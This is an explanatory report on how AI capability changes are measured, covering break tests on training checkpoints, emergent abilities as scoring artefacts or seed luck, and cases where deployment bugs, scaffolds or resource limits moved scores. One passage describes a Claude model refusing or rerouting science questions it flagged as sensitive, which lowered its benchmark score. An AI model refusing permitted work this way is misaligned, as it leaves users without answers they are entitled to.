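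The expression simplifies to *f*(*t* + Δ) − 2*f*(*t*) + *f*(*t* − Δ). Suppose each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The middle score counts double, which multiplies its variance by four, so the expression's variance is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and its standard deviation is 2.4 points. The largest of 50 such values is typically about 5.5 points. A real, lasting four-point rise adds only four points to the expression at the right step, so the formula would usually give the wrong step.

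The remedy is to simulate scores from a null model, a smooth learning curve without a break, and record the formula's largest value in each simulation, as with the tests for structural breaks. For a flat curve with the noise above, about one simulation in 20 would exceed 7.5 points, so a break would need a larger value to be significant at the 5% level. The simulated curve should normally bend, because ordinary learning also speeds up and slows down. But if the curve is flexible enough to follow the jump itself, the test will miss real breaks, so it makes sense to try several curves.

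Using more scores also helps, since the formula uses only three at a time. In this example, the difference between the average of the five checkpoints before a date and the average of the five after it has a standard error of 0.6 points. If scores are otherwise flat, a four-point rise is easy to detect, even allowing for a search over 50 dates.

Repeated runs provide another check. If the break's position were due to noise alone, with 50 possible steps in each of three runs, the second and third breaks would both fall within two checkpoints of the first about 1% of the time. The consistent timing in Chen and colleagues' three runs is therefore better evidence than the formula's output for any one of them. Agreement between seeds can't rule out a shared cause, such as a change in the learning rate, but the runs' warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises) ended at step 10,000,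 well before the jump.

### Change-point software on grammar tests

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied more formal methods to a small model trained on 100 million words. For each of the 67 BLiMP tests, they tracked the gap in perplexity (a measure of how improbable the model makes a text) between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They sorted the tests by whether the average gap had the right sign in the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints. They then dated the change in each gap with two methods:

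- CUSUM, in the version they used, picks the date with the biggest difference between the average gap before and after it.
- The Python library ruptures divides the series into segments that are as uniform as possible, usually with a penalty for each extra segment.

| Pattern | Tests | Average CUSUM date (step) | Average ruptures date (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
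| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

No test went from right to wrong. The 24 persistent failures show that a sharp change in a model's behaviour need not be an improvement. Manna and colleagues suggest that common word pairs mislead the model early in training. For example, it tends to prefer "Patrick is about to talk to" to "Patrick is irritating to talk to", and "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English.

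The dates are less convincing. The two methods often disagree. For one test of verb use, CUSUM puts the change at step 30,000 and ruptures puts it at step 8,200. This version of CUSUM gives too much weight to the ends of the series, where one of the two averages it compares contains few checkpoints. With 40 checkpoints, splitting after the second makes the difference between the averages more than twice as noisy as splitting in the middle. CUSUM placed 18 of the 67 changes at step 350, the second checkpoint listed, and eight at step 28,000 or later in a run of 30,800 steps. Some of the early dates may be right, since models change quickly at first, but the method would favour the ends anyway.

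All 67 break dates found by the ruptures software fall on only five training steps between 3,450 and 9,750. This may be because the software, by default, checks only every fifth point for a break. If so, the dates look more alike than they are, which weakens the evidence for the critical period that Manna and colleagues infer around steps 5,000 to 7,000.

They also report that CUSUM dates differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.0006). But a test that was wrong early and right late will tend to have a late change almost by definition, so much of that difference comes from how the tests were sorted into groups.

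The study controls for some problems by using a continuous measure instead of accuracy, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs per test, and excluding the very ends of the series. Attention weights in different layers also began to diverge at around steps 4,000 to 6,000, which gives some independent support for a change then. But the study used only one seed, so it does not control for seed variance, and it reports no simulation of what its methods would find in noise. The listed warm-up lasts 32,000 steps, longer than the whole run. If that figure is right, the learning rate was still rising throughout, and at step 6,000 it was less than a fifth of its planned maximum.

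Other recent studies have similar gaps. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measured how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer of a model to the next. The change-point algorithm PELT found a break at step 256 across 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the measure was 67% higher after it. Rahbar had predicted a jump later, when induction heads form. A control with shuffled labels shows that the measure responds to real linguistic structure, but not whether the break is larger than noise would produce.

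*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, a change much too large to be noise. It is less clear whether the rise was sudden. The window covers less than 2% of the whole run, but the model had seen about 30 times as much text by the end of the window as at the start.

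*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare. Several statistics, including word length and the number of correctly spelled words, changed together while the loss stayed smooth. But these statistics all describe the same generated text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a measurement inside the model or a second run would be.

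### Training events that move scores

Developers often cause abrupt changes themselves, commonly by lowering the learning rate. At a high rate, each update can overshoot, so the weights keep moving around a good solution without settling into it. A lower rate lets them settle, and loss can fall and scores can rise quickly. The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the latest training data caused it. The score of an earlier checkpoint may also understate how good the model already was, because lowering the rate at that point would have produced a similar improvement.

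A new data mix can raise scores too, especially if it contains more mathematics, code or text that resembles the test. Developers often introduce such data while lowering the learning rate, so they can't separate the two effects using the training log alone. To isolate the effect of the data, a team can start two branches from the same checkpoint, give both the same learning-rate schedule, and change the data in only one.

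When a team trains several models on the same schedule, a scheduled change usually shows up at the same step in all of them. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, a reduction in weight decay at step 4,750 slightly bent every loss curve at that step. The learning-rate warm-up also overlapped with the start of the jump in in-context learning. But the jump came earlier in models with the modified architecture, which had the same schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain its timing.

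Loss spikes can produce false jumps in both directions. Scores may drop during a spike and then recover, and an evaluator who sees only the recovery could mistake it for progress. Evaluators should therefore compare the recovered score with the score before the spike. Restarting an unstable run can have similar effects. Chen and colleagues stopped their analysis at 300,000 steps partly because longer runs often needed restarts or changes in numerical precision, which they say "force artificial phase transitions".

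The switch from predicting text to reinforcement learning changes what the model is rewarded for, so a jump in scores is unsurprising. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning and some from following the test's format. Suppose a model leaves out the required final answer line on 30% of questions, but would have been right on 60% of those. Learning to write that line would add 18 percentage points to its score without improving its mathematics. Re-marking the answers from before the switch with a more lenient rule would show how much of the jump came from format.

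### Checkpoint spacing

Widely spaced checkpoints can make gradual progress look sudden. If a score climbs steadily by six points over 3,000 steps, a developer who saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps may see the whole rise between two neighbouring scores, while one who saves every 500 steps will see six rises of one point each. If the noise is also one point, none of those smaller rises will stand out, and comparing only neighbouring checkpoints may miss the change. Choosing a larger Δ or averaging several checkpoints on each side avoids this.

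Many projects double the interval between checkpoints to save storage, which can also make steady progress look as if it is accelerating. Suppose a score starts at 40 and rises by one point every 1,000 steps. At steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, it will be 41, 42, 44, 48 and 56. The gains double from one checkpoint to the next, so the score appears to climb faster and faster on a chart that spaces the checkpoints evenly. Software that ignores the number of steps between checkpoints can produce the same error. Estimating the slope per training step avoids it.

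Filling in missing scores can hide a break. If the evaluator uses a straight line between two checkpoints to estimate the score halfway, the gains on either side are equal, so Chen and colleagues' formula gives exactly zero there. Sparse checkpoints can also merge separate events. Chen and colleagues note that their checkpoints were too far apart to show whether BERT learned to use short and long stretches of context one after the other, though it seemed to improve at both at the same moment.

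## Are emergent abilities real jumps, scoring artefacts or luck of the seed?

The best-known claims of sudden improvement compare models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run. Strict scoring and small test sets explain part of the evidence for these claims. Luck of the random seed may explain more of it, because researchers usually train only one model at each size. Some abilities seem to appear only past a certain point, although scores may then climb gradually.

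### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They measured size by parameter count and by training compute, the number of calculations used in training. On their charts, scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from smaller models.

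| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the architecture was the cause. PaLM later passed without a major change of architecture. But the PaLM that passed was nearly nine times larger than the next one down, which had 62 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the chart whether the ability jumped or rose gradually between those sizes.

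Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their claim, which is that marking only the final answer could hide gradual progress. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes where the scores were flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only has to pick an option.

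### How strict scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a simple model. Suppose a correct answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

chance of a fully correct answer = *p*ᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens = *L* × (1 − *p*)

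The table shows what happens to a ten-token answer as *p* rises in equal steps.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Fully correct answers | Chance of no correct answers in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% | almost zero |

If answers are ten tokens long and token errors are independent, raising accuracy per token from 50% to 80% raises the exact-match score (the share of fully correct answers) from 0.1% to 10.7%. One more percentage point of accuracy per token adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score at the start of that range and 1.3 points at the end. Steady progress per token therefore looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb in the exact-match score.

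A small test set makes the flat stretch look flatter. The model in the first row will most likely get none of 100 questions right. That score is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, which corresponds to an accuracy per token of 0.7, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability completely. An evaluator would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from this model, and about 100,000 to measure its success rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

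Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested these predictions on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match and added questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also deliberately created apparent jumps in small image classifiers, which otherwise improved smoothly with size, by giving credit only when a model classified a whole set of images correctly.

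The independence assumption matters, as they acknowledge. If accuracy per token were 0.8 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, the average would still be 0.5, but the model would answer about 5.4% of questions perfectly instead of 0.1%. The later climb would then start from a higher level and look less abrupt.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench relied on one of two scoring rules: exact match, or credit for giving the correct option the highest probability. This fits the paper's explanation that the jumps are scoring artefacts, but how strongly it supports that explanation depends on how common the two rules were. If most BIG-Bench tasks used them, most claims of emergence would involve them whatever the cause. The figure also doesn't show how many of the jumps disappeared after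 rescoring.

Selection can also produce apparent jumps. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring measures and ten model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations. Researchers searching that many curves would find some sudden rises by chance.

### Exact success can still matter

Someone who asks a model to add up invoices needs every digit to be right. For that person, a model that succeeds 10.7% of the time is about 110 times as useful as one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, even if both lie on a smooth curve. The scoring argument explains the shape of the curve, but the difference between the models is still real.

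*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the argument is mainly about predictability. If people call an ability emergent because they could not predict it, and a different measure would have let them predict it, then its emergence was a mirage in that sense. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves write that language models may still have emergent abilities, though some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages.

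### A threshold in the loss

The strongest evidence that some abilities have a real starting point comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They then compared each model's scores on 12 tests with its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

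On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues describe the pattern as:

score above guessing = 0 if the loss is above the threshold

score above guessing = a rising function of further falls in loss once it is below the threshold

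This is closer to a slope change than a level shift, since scores climbed gradually after the threshold. It can still look like a jump on a chart of scores against model size if none of the plotted models falls just past the threshold.

Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to check whether scoring had created the threshold. The first, the average probability of the correct option, turned upwards at about the same loss. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to make jumps disappear in Google's LaMDA models. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

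The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve it without learning to answer any of the questions. On a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always chooses A with full confidence averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets a better score of 0.75, even though it is also guessing. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. In their reading of the LaMDA results, only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks, although they had to infer how the earlier paper had scaled its scores.

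This evidence is strongest for MMLU. With 14,042 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the flat stretch can't hide much progress. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, where Du and colleagues marked only final answers and reported no continuous measure, so strict scoring could still explain the threshold. A formal comparison with a smooth bend would also make the exact threshold more convincing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites work by Steinhardt as further evidence of emergence under continuous measures.

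### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A smooth curve is not always a predictable one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the steps between a model's probabilities and its marks on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, using five model families:

1. Take the probability that the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
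2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options add up to 100%.
3. Mark the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the logarithm of the first quantity correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After the second step, the share fell to 40%, and the third step weakened the correlations further.

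Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option 40% will be right if the remaining 60% is split evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it all goes to one of them. A forecaster who knows exactly how the correct option's probability will grow still can't tell which will happen. Shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, because they affect the score only when one of those options is competing with the right answer.

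Switching from the second quantity to the Brier score did little to weaken or restore the correlation, since the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. The 2023 paper's advice to use continuous measures for forecasting therefore has limits. Continuous measures help with long answers, where strict marking is the main problem, but they may not make multiple-choice results predictable.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

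Most charts of emergence show one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained many models that differed only in their random seed (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025, revised February 2026).

| Task | What the researchers varied | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | Number of layers, width of layers | 200 |
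| Counting through sequences of 60 after training on up to 30 | Number of layers, width of layers | 250 |
| MMLU, with partly reset Qwen2.5 models | Model size, share of MMLU questions in training | 80 in the main experiments, 20 in some |
| Turning statements into questions | Number of layers, mix of training sentences | 80 |

In many settings, the models fell into two groups, one that had mostly failed and one that had mostly succeeded, with few in between. This distribution is bimodal, or two-peaked, whereas ordinary seed variance spreads scores around one typical value.

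On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy changed more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that many jumps come from a gradual change in the probability that a run succeeds. Each run either succeeds or fails, so a chart with one run per model size shows a jump whenever runs at neighbouring sizes happen to have different outcomes.

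In their counting experiment, one choice of seed produced a curve with a sharp jump, and another produced nearly steady improvement. These were the most extreme of 250 curves, so they show the range of possible results rather than a typical difference. Sharing a seed doesn't link models of different sizes, so each curve is just one random draw per size.

One change was abrupt even across the whole population of addition models. No very small model succeeded, but some runs did once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

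Strict marking alone does not explain the two groups. For addition, the groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. For MMLU, they applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss. The test measures how far data depart from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak, and it rejected a single peak (p < 0.001).

In the MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and the output layer of each Qwen model, then trained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the 500-million-parameter models scored near 0% and the others at least 25%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the models near 0% were failing to give valid answers. The split mostly reflects whether a model learned the format of the test, and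 to a lesser extent how much knowledge it recovered.

In the grammar task, the training examples were consistent with two rules for forming a question: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is the correct rule in English. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences, so a model scored about 0% if it consistently applied the first rule and about 100% if it consistently applied the second. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, following neither rule reliably. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

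In these experiments, the probability of success sometimes rose abruptly too. When the share of training sentences that favoured the correct grammar rule reached 10%, the average score rose from near zero to about 80%, though testing more closely spaced shares might have shown a more gradual rise.

### From a 10% to a 60% chance of success

Suppose failed runs score 5% on a test and successful runs score 90%. At one size, 10% of seeds succeed, and at a larger size 60% do. The average score rises from 13.5% to 56%. A developer who trains one model at each size will see one of four results:

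| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 54% | A jump of 85 points |
| Fails | Fails | 36% | No progress |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 6% | Ability already present |
| Succeeds | Fails | 4% | A loss of 85 points |

If we add four sizes in between, so that the chance of success rises in equal steps from 10% to 60%, the average score rises in a straight line, by 8.5 points per step. But a single run at each size would still score either 5% or 90%, and there would most likely be at least one jump.

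With the six probabilities in the same example, about two-thirds of single-run charts would include at least one fall, where a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. If a gradual change in the chance of success explained most published jumps, such falls should be common. Zhao and colleagues do point to BIG-Bench tasks with erratic curves, but the well-known examples, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, stay low over several sizes and then rise. Only repeated runs could show whether the chance of success rose quite quickly from almost none to almost certain, or whether people picked the cleanest curves out of a large collection.

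### Averages, error bars and break tests

In the example, the average at the larger size is 56%, but no model scores near that. The average mixes how often runs succeed with how well successful runs do. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models got wider. The successful runs improved throughout, but for a while fewer runs succeeded.

Error bars from a few seeds can be badly wrong. At the smaller size, there is a 73% chance that all three runs fail. The developer would then report a score of about 5% with almost no variation, and could conclude that the model is too small for the task. The developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

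Tests that assume scores follow a bell curve are also unreliable here. Suppose the developer trains ten models at each size, and one succeeds at the smaller size and six at the larger. A standard *t*-test on the scores gives a p-value of about 0.02. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the counts of successes and failures and tends to give p-values that are too high, gives 0.057. If the success rates stayed the same with 20 models at each size, Fisher's test would give 0.002, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

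Tests for structural breaks can be even more misleading. If five models of increasing size each have a 50% chance of success, a quarter of such series will contain exactly one switch between failure and success, for example 5, 5, 5, 90, 90. Two flat lines fit that series perfectly, so a test for a level shift would show overwhelming evidence of a break even though the chance of success never changed. To avoid this error, a simulation of the series has to draw each score from a low group and a high group, as the training runs do, rather than use independent, normally distributed errors.

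### Replications and exceptions

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that luck plays a similar role in ordinary language models. They used ten runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the training step at which they did so varied a lot between seeds.

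They also looked for a cause inside the models. When a model learned the task, its attention patterns changed between the same two checkpoints. Copying the new patterns of 16 attention heads into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. They chose those heads for their large individual effects on the same prompt, which would tend to inflate the recovery, but a recovery this large is still good evidence that attention was the bottleneck.

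Their main tests used a single prompt per task, so the results are better evidence about narrow skills than about benchmark scores. That may be why they differ so much from the results in *PolyPythias*, where van der Wal and colleagues found that overall accuracy was generally consistent between seeds at the same five model sizes. If models trained from different seeds learn many small skills at different times, the differences can largely cancel out in a broad average.

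Runs can also split into two groups in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), runs with identical code, data and settings either got stuck or went on to solve most of the equations. With the most effective remedy, a different way of choosing practice problems, six of eight runs escaped, and those six solved 83% of the equations on average. With only eight runs, the true escape rate is very uncertain (95% interval roughly 35 to 97%). The paper reports the average for the escaped runs separately because the average over all runs is so noisy.

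The seed does not always make much difference. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with three seeds in each of six configurations, and the point at which induction heads formed varied little between seeds. A formula based on batch size and context length predicted that point well. These 18 runs make frequent failures to form induction heads unlikely, but if one run in ten failed, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing no failures in 18 runs.

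Nobody has published a comparable experiment on models near the frontier, because training even ten of them would cost too much. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, success generally became more common as models got larger, so a frontier model probably depends less on luck to acquire abilities that much smaller models often acquire. Luck could still matter for abilities that the frontier model is only just capable of acquiring.

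### Which claims survive

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents emergence as contested, with some researchers pointing to sudden thresholds and others to smooth underlying measures. The answer depends on which claim about emergence someone is making.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Small models cannot do arithmetic at all | Wrong-token counts and larger test sets reveal partial ability | Larger models give far more fully correct answers |
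| MMLU scores leave the guessing level only after a certain point | Some of the rise may come from learning the answer format | The probability of the correct option turns at about the same loss |
| An ability requires one particular model size | Seeds, data and training methods move the size | Some models are too small to succeed with any seed tried |
| Nobody could have predicted the rise | Continuous measures often improve earlier | Multiple-choice marks remain hard to predict |

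The claim that abilities emerge at a particular model size is the weakest. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. These comparisons don't isolate the cause, but they rule out a fixed size for all models. One type of architecture can still have a minimum size. For example, none of Zhao and colleagues' one-layer models could count beyond the lengths they had trained on, however wide the layer was.

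These arguments give no reason to doubt a well-measured difference between two existing models, although a second training run with the same recipe might not reproduce it.

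## Did the model change, or did the measurement?

A comparison between two models is fair only if both were given the same test under the same conditions. A test for structural breaks can't check this, because it uses only scores and dates. The same scores give the same F statistic whether a developer has improved the model, doubled the time limit, repaired faulty questions or fixed a bug in the marking software. Any of these can produce a level shift by raising all later scores. Similarly, a shorter time limit, new faulty questions or a new marking bug can make a model look worse when it isn't.

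### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had become worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. The researchers asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

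Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score zero, even though neither could tell primes from composites. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

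The final version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Instruction | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | Answer directly | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer directly | 50.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4's fall from 84.0% to 51.1% is about 17 standard errors, so something had certainly changed. A new default answer can't be the whole explanation, because the March version scored well above 50% on a balanced test. But the March version's score probably depended on easy cases. About 95% of the composite numbers in the range that Chen, Zaharia and Zou sampled have a factor below 30, and the March version could reject many of those by checking, for example, whether they were even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites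 with a factor below 30.

The June version had also largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The same thing happened on a second task, counting "happy numbers" (numbers that reach 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of their squared digits). Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, but the instruction to reason had added 56.6 points in March and only 3.2 in June. Without the instruction, accuracy was about 27% in March and 32% in June, so there was no loss when the model answered directly.

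Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. The June version may still have been able to reason through these problems, given the right prompt. Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed a large change in behaviour, which left users whose prompts had stopped working worse off, but their results don't settle whether capability fell.

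### Faults between the model and the user

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. They were right, although the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

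Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The symptoms also differed between the hardware platforms that run Claude, so complaints didn't point to a single cause. The company had not been running its evaluations continuously on the systems that served customers, and it then promised to do so.

Averaging would have hidden much of the damage anyway. At its worst, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet, according to *Plausibly Wrong*, an essay on the episode. If a misrouted request were 12 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average score would fall by only 1.9 points, less than the standard error of a single score on 500 questions. Yet the bug affected about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because each sent many requests.

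A second episode, in spring 2026, came from changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

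Anthropic had reversed all three by April 20. An evaluator who tested the same models through the API, which gives programmers direct access to a model, would have found no change. The deletion bug was hard to reproduce because it needed an idle session, and an unrelated change suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found that it caused a 3% drop on one evaluation only after removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests.

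A wave of complaints can have several causes. OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its programming agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults, with no single large problem.

### Watching deployed models

Outsiders can monitor models too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method of requesting a single token from a model and recording the probabilities of the possible choices. The researchers did this every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints (addresses at which companies offer a model) and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for one based on MMLU questions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM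 APIs* (2026) extends monitoring to endpoints that don't provide probabilities and reports a trial on 131 of them.

These methods are sensitive because even a tiny change to a model can alter its probabilities. For the same reason, an alarm doesn't show that the model has become better or worse. Checking that requires a benchmark, and daily benchmark scores are noisy. At least one public tracker has tested Claude Code on 50 programming tasks once a day. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, the difference between two days' scores has a standard error of 8.2 points from randomness in the answers alone. Comparing weekly averages reduces this to 3.1 points. Running 300 tasks five times each would reduce the daily figure to 1.5 points but require 30 times as many attempts.

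Sometimes the model behind a name changes from one question to the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screened prompts for sensitive subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in results from the testing company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score partly measures Opus 4.8. The second partly measures how cautious the screening was, so Anthropic could change it at any time by adjusting the screening, without any change to the underlying model.

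### Memory, time limits and repaired tasks

Agents write and run programs during a test, so their scores depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, keeping the tasks and surrounding software the same. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory.

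The gain had two causes. Tripling the limits made the test more reliable by cutting the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. Success rates barely moved, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost four points, because it also made the test easier. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and try approaches that had been impossible before.

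Such changes can affect two models differently even when they take the same test. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science tools and ran out of memory, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit, so a strict limit favours the second group. The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, providing five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it did not measure this formally. It recommends being sceptical of leads of less than three points until evaluators document and match their setups.

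The tasks can also change. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. Nine of them depended on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark was built, so an unchanged model could have lost points over time. Eight more allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points.

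Evaluators also leave tasks out. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that infrastructure issues limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A score of 70% on 477 problems could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, manages the text it receives and determines when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing the scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points on a test of general assistant tasks. That figure is the largest of many comparisons,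 so it shouldn't be read as a typical difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold at the harder level of the test.

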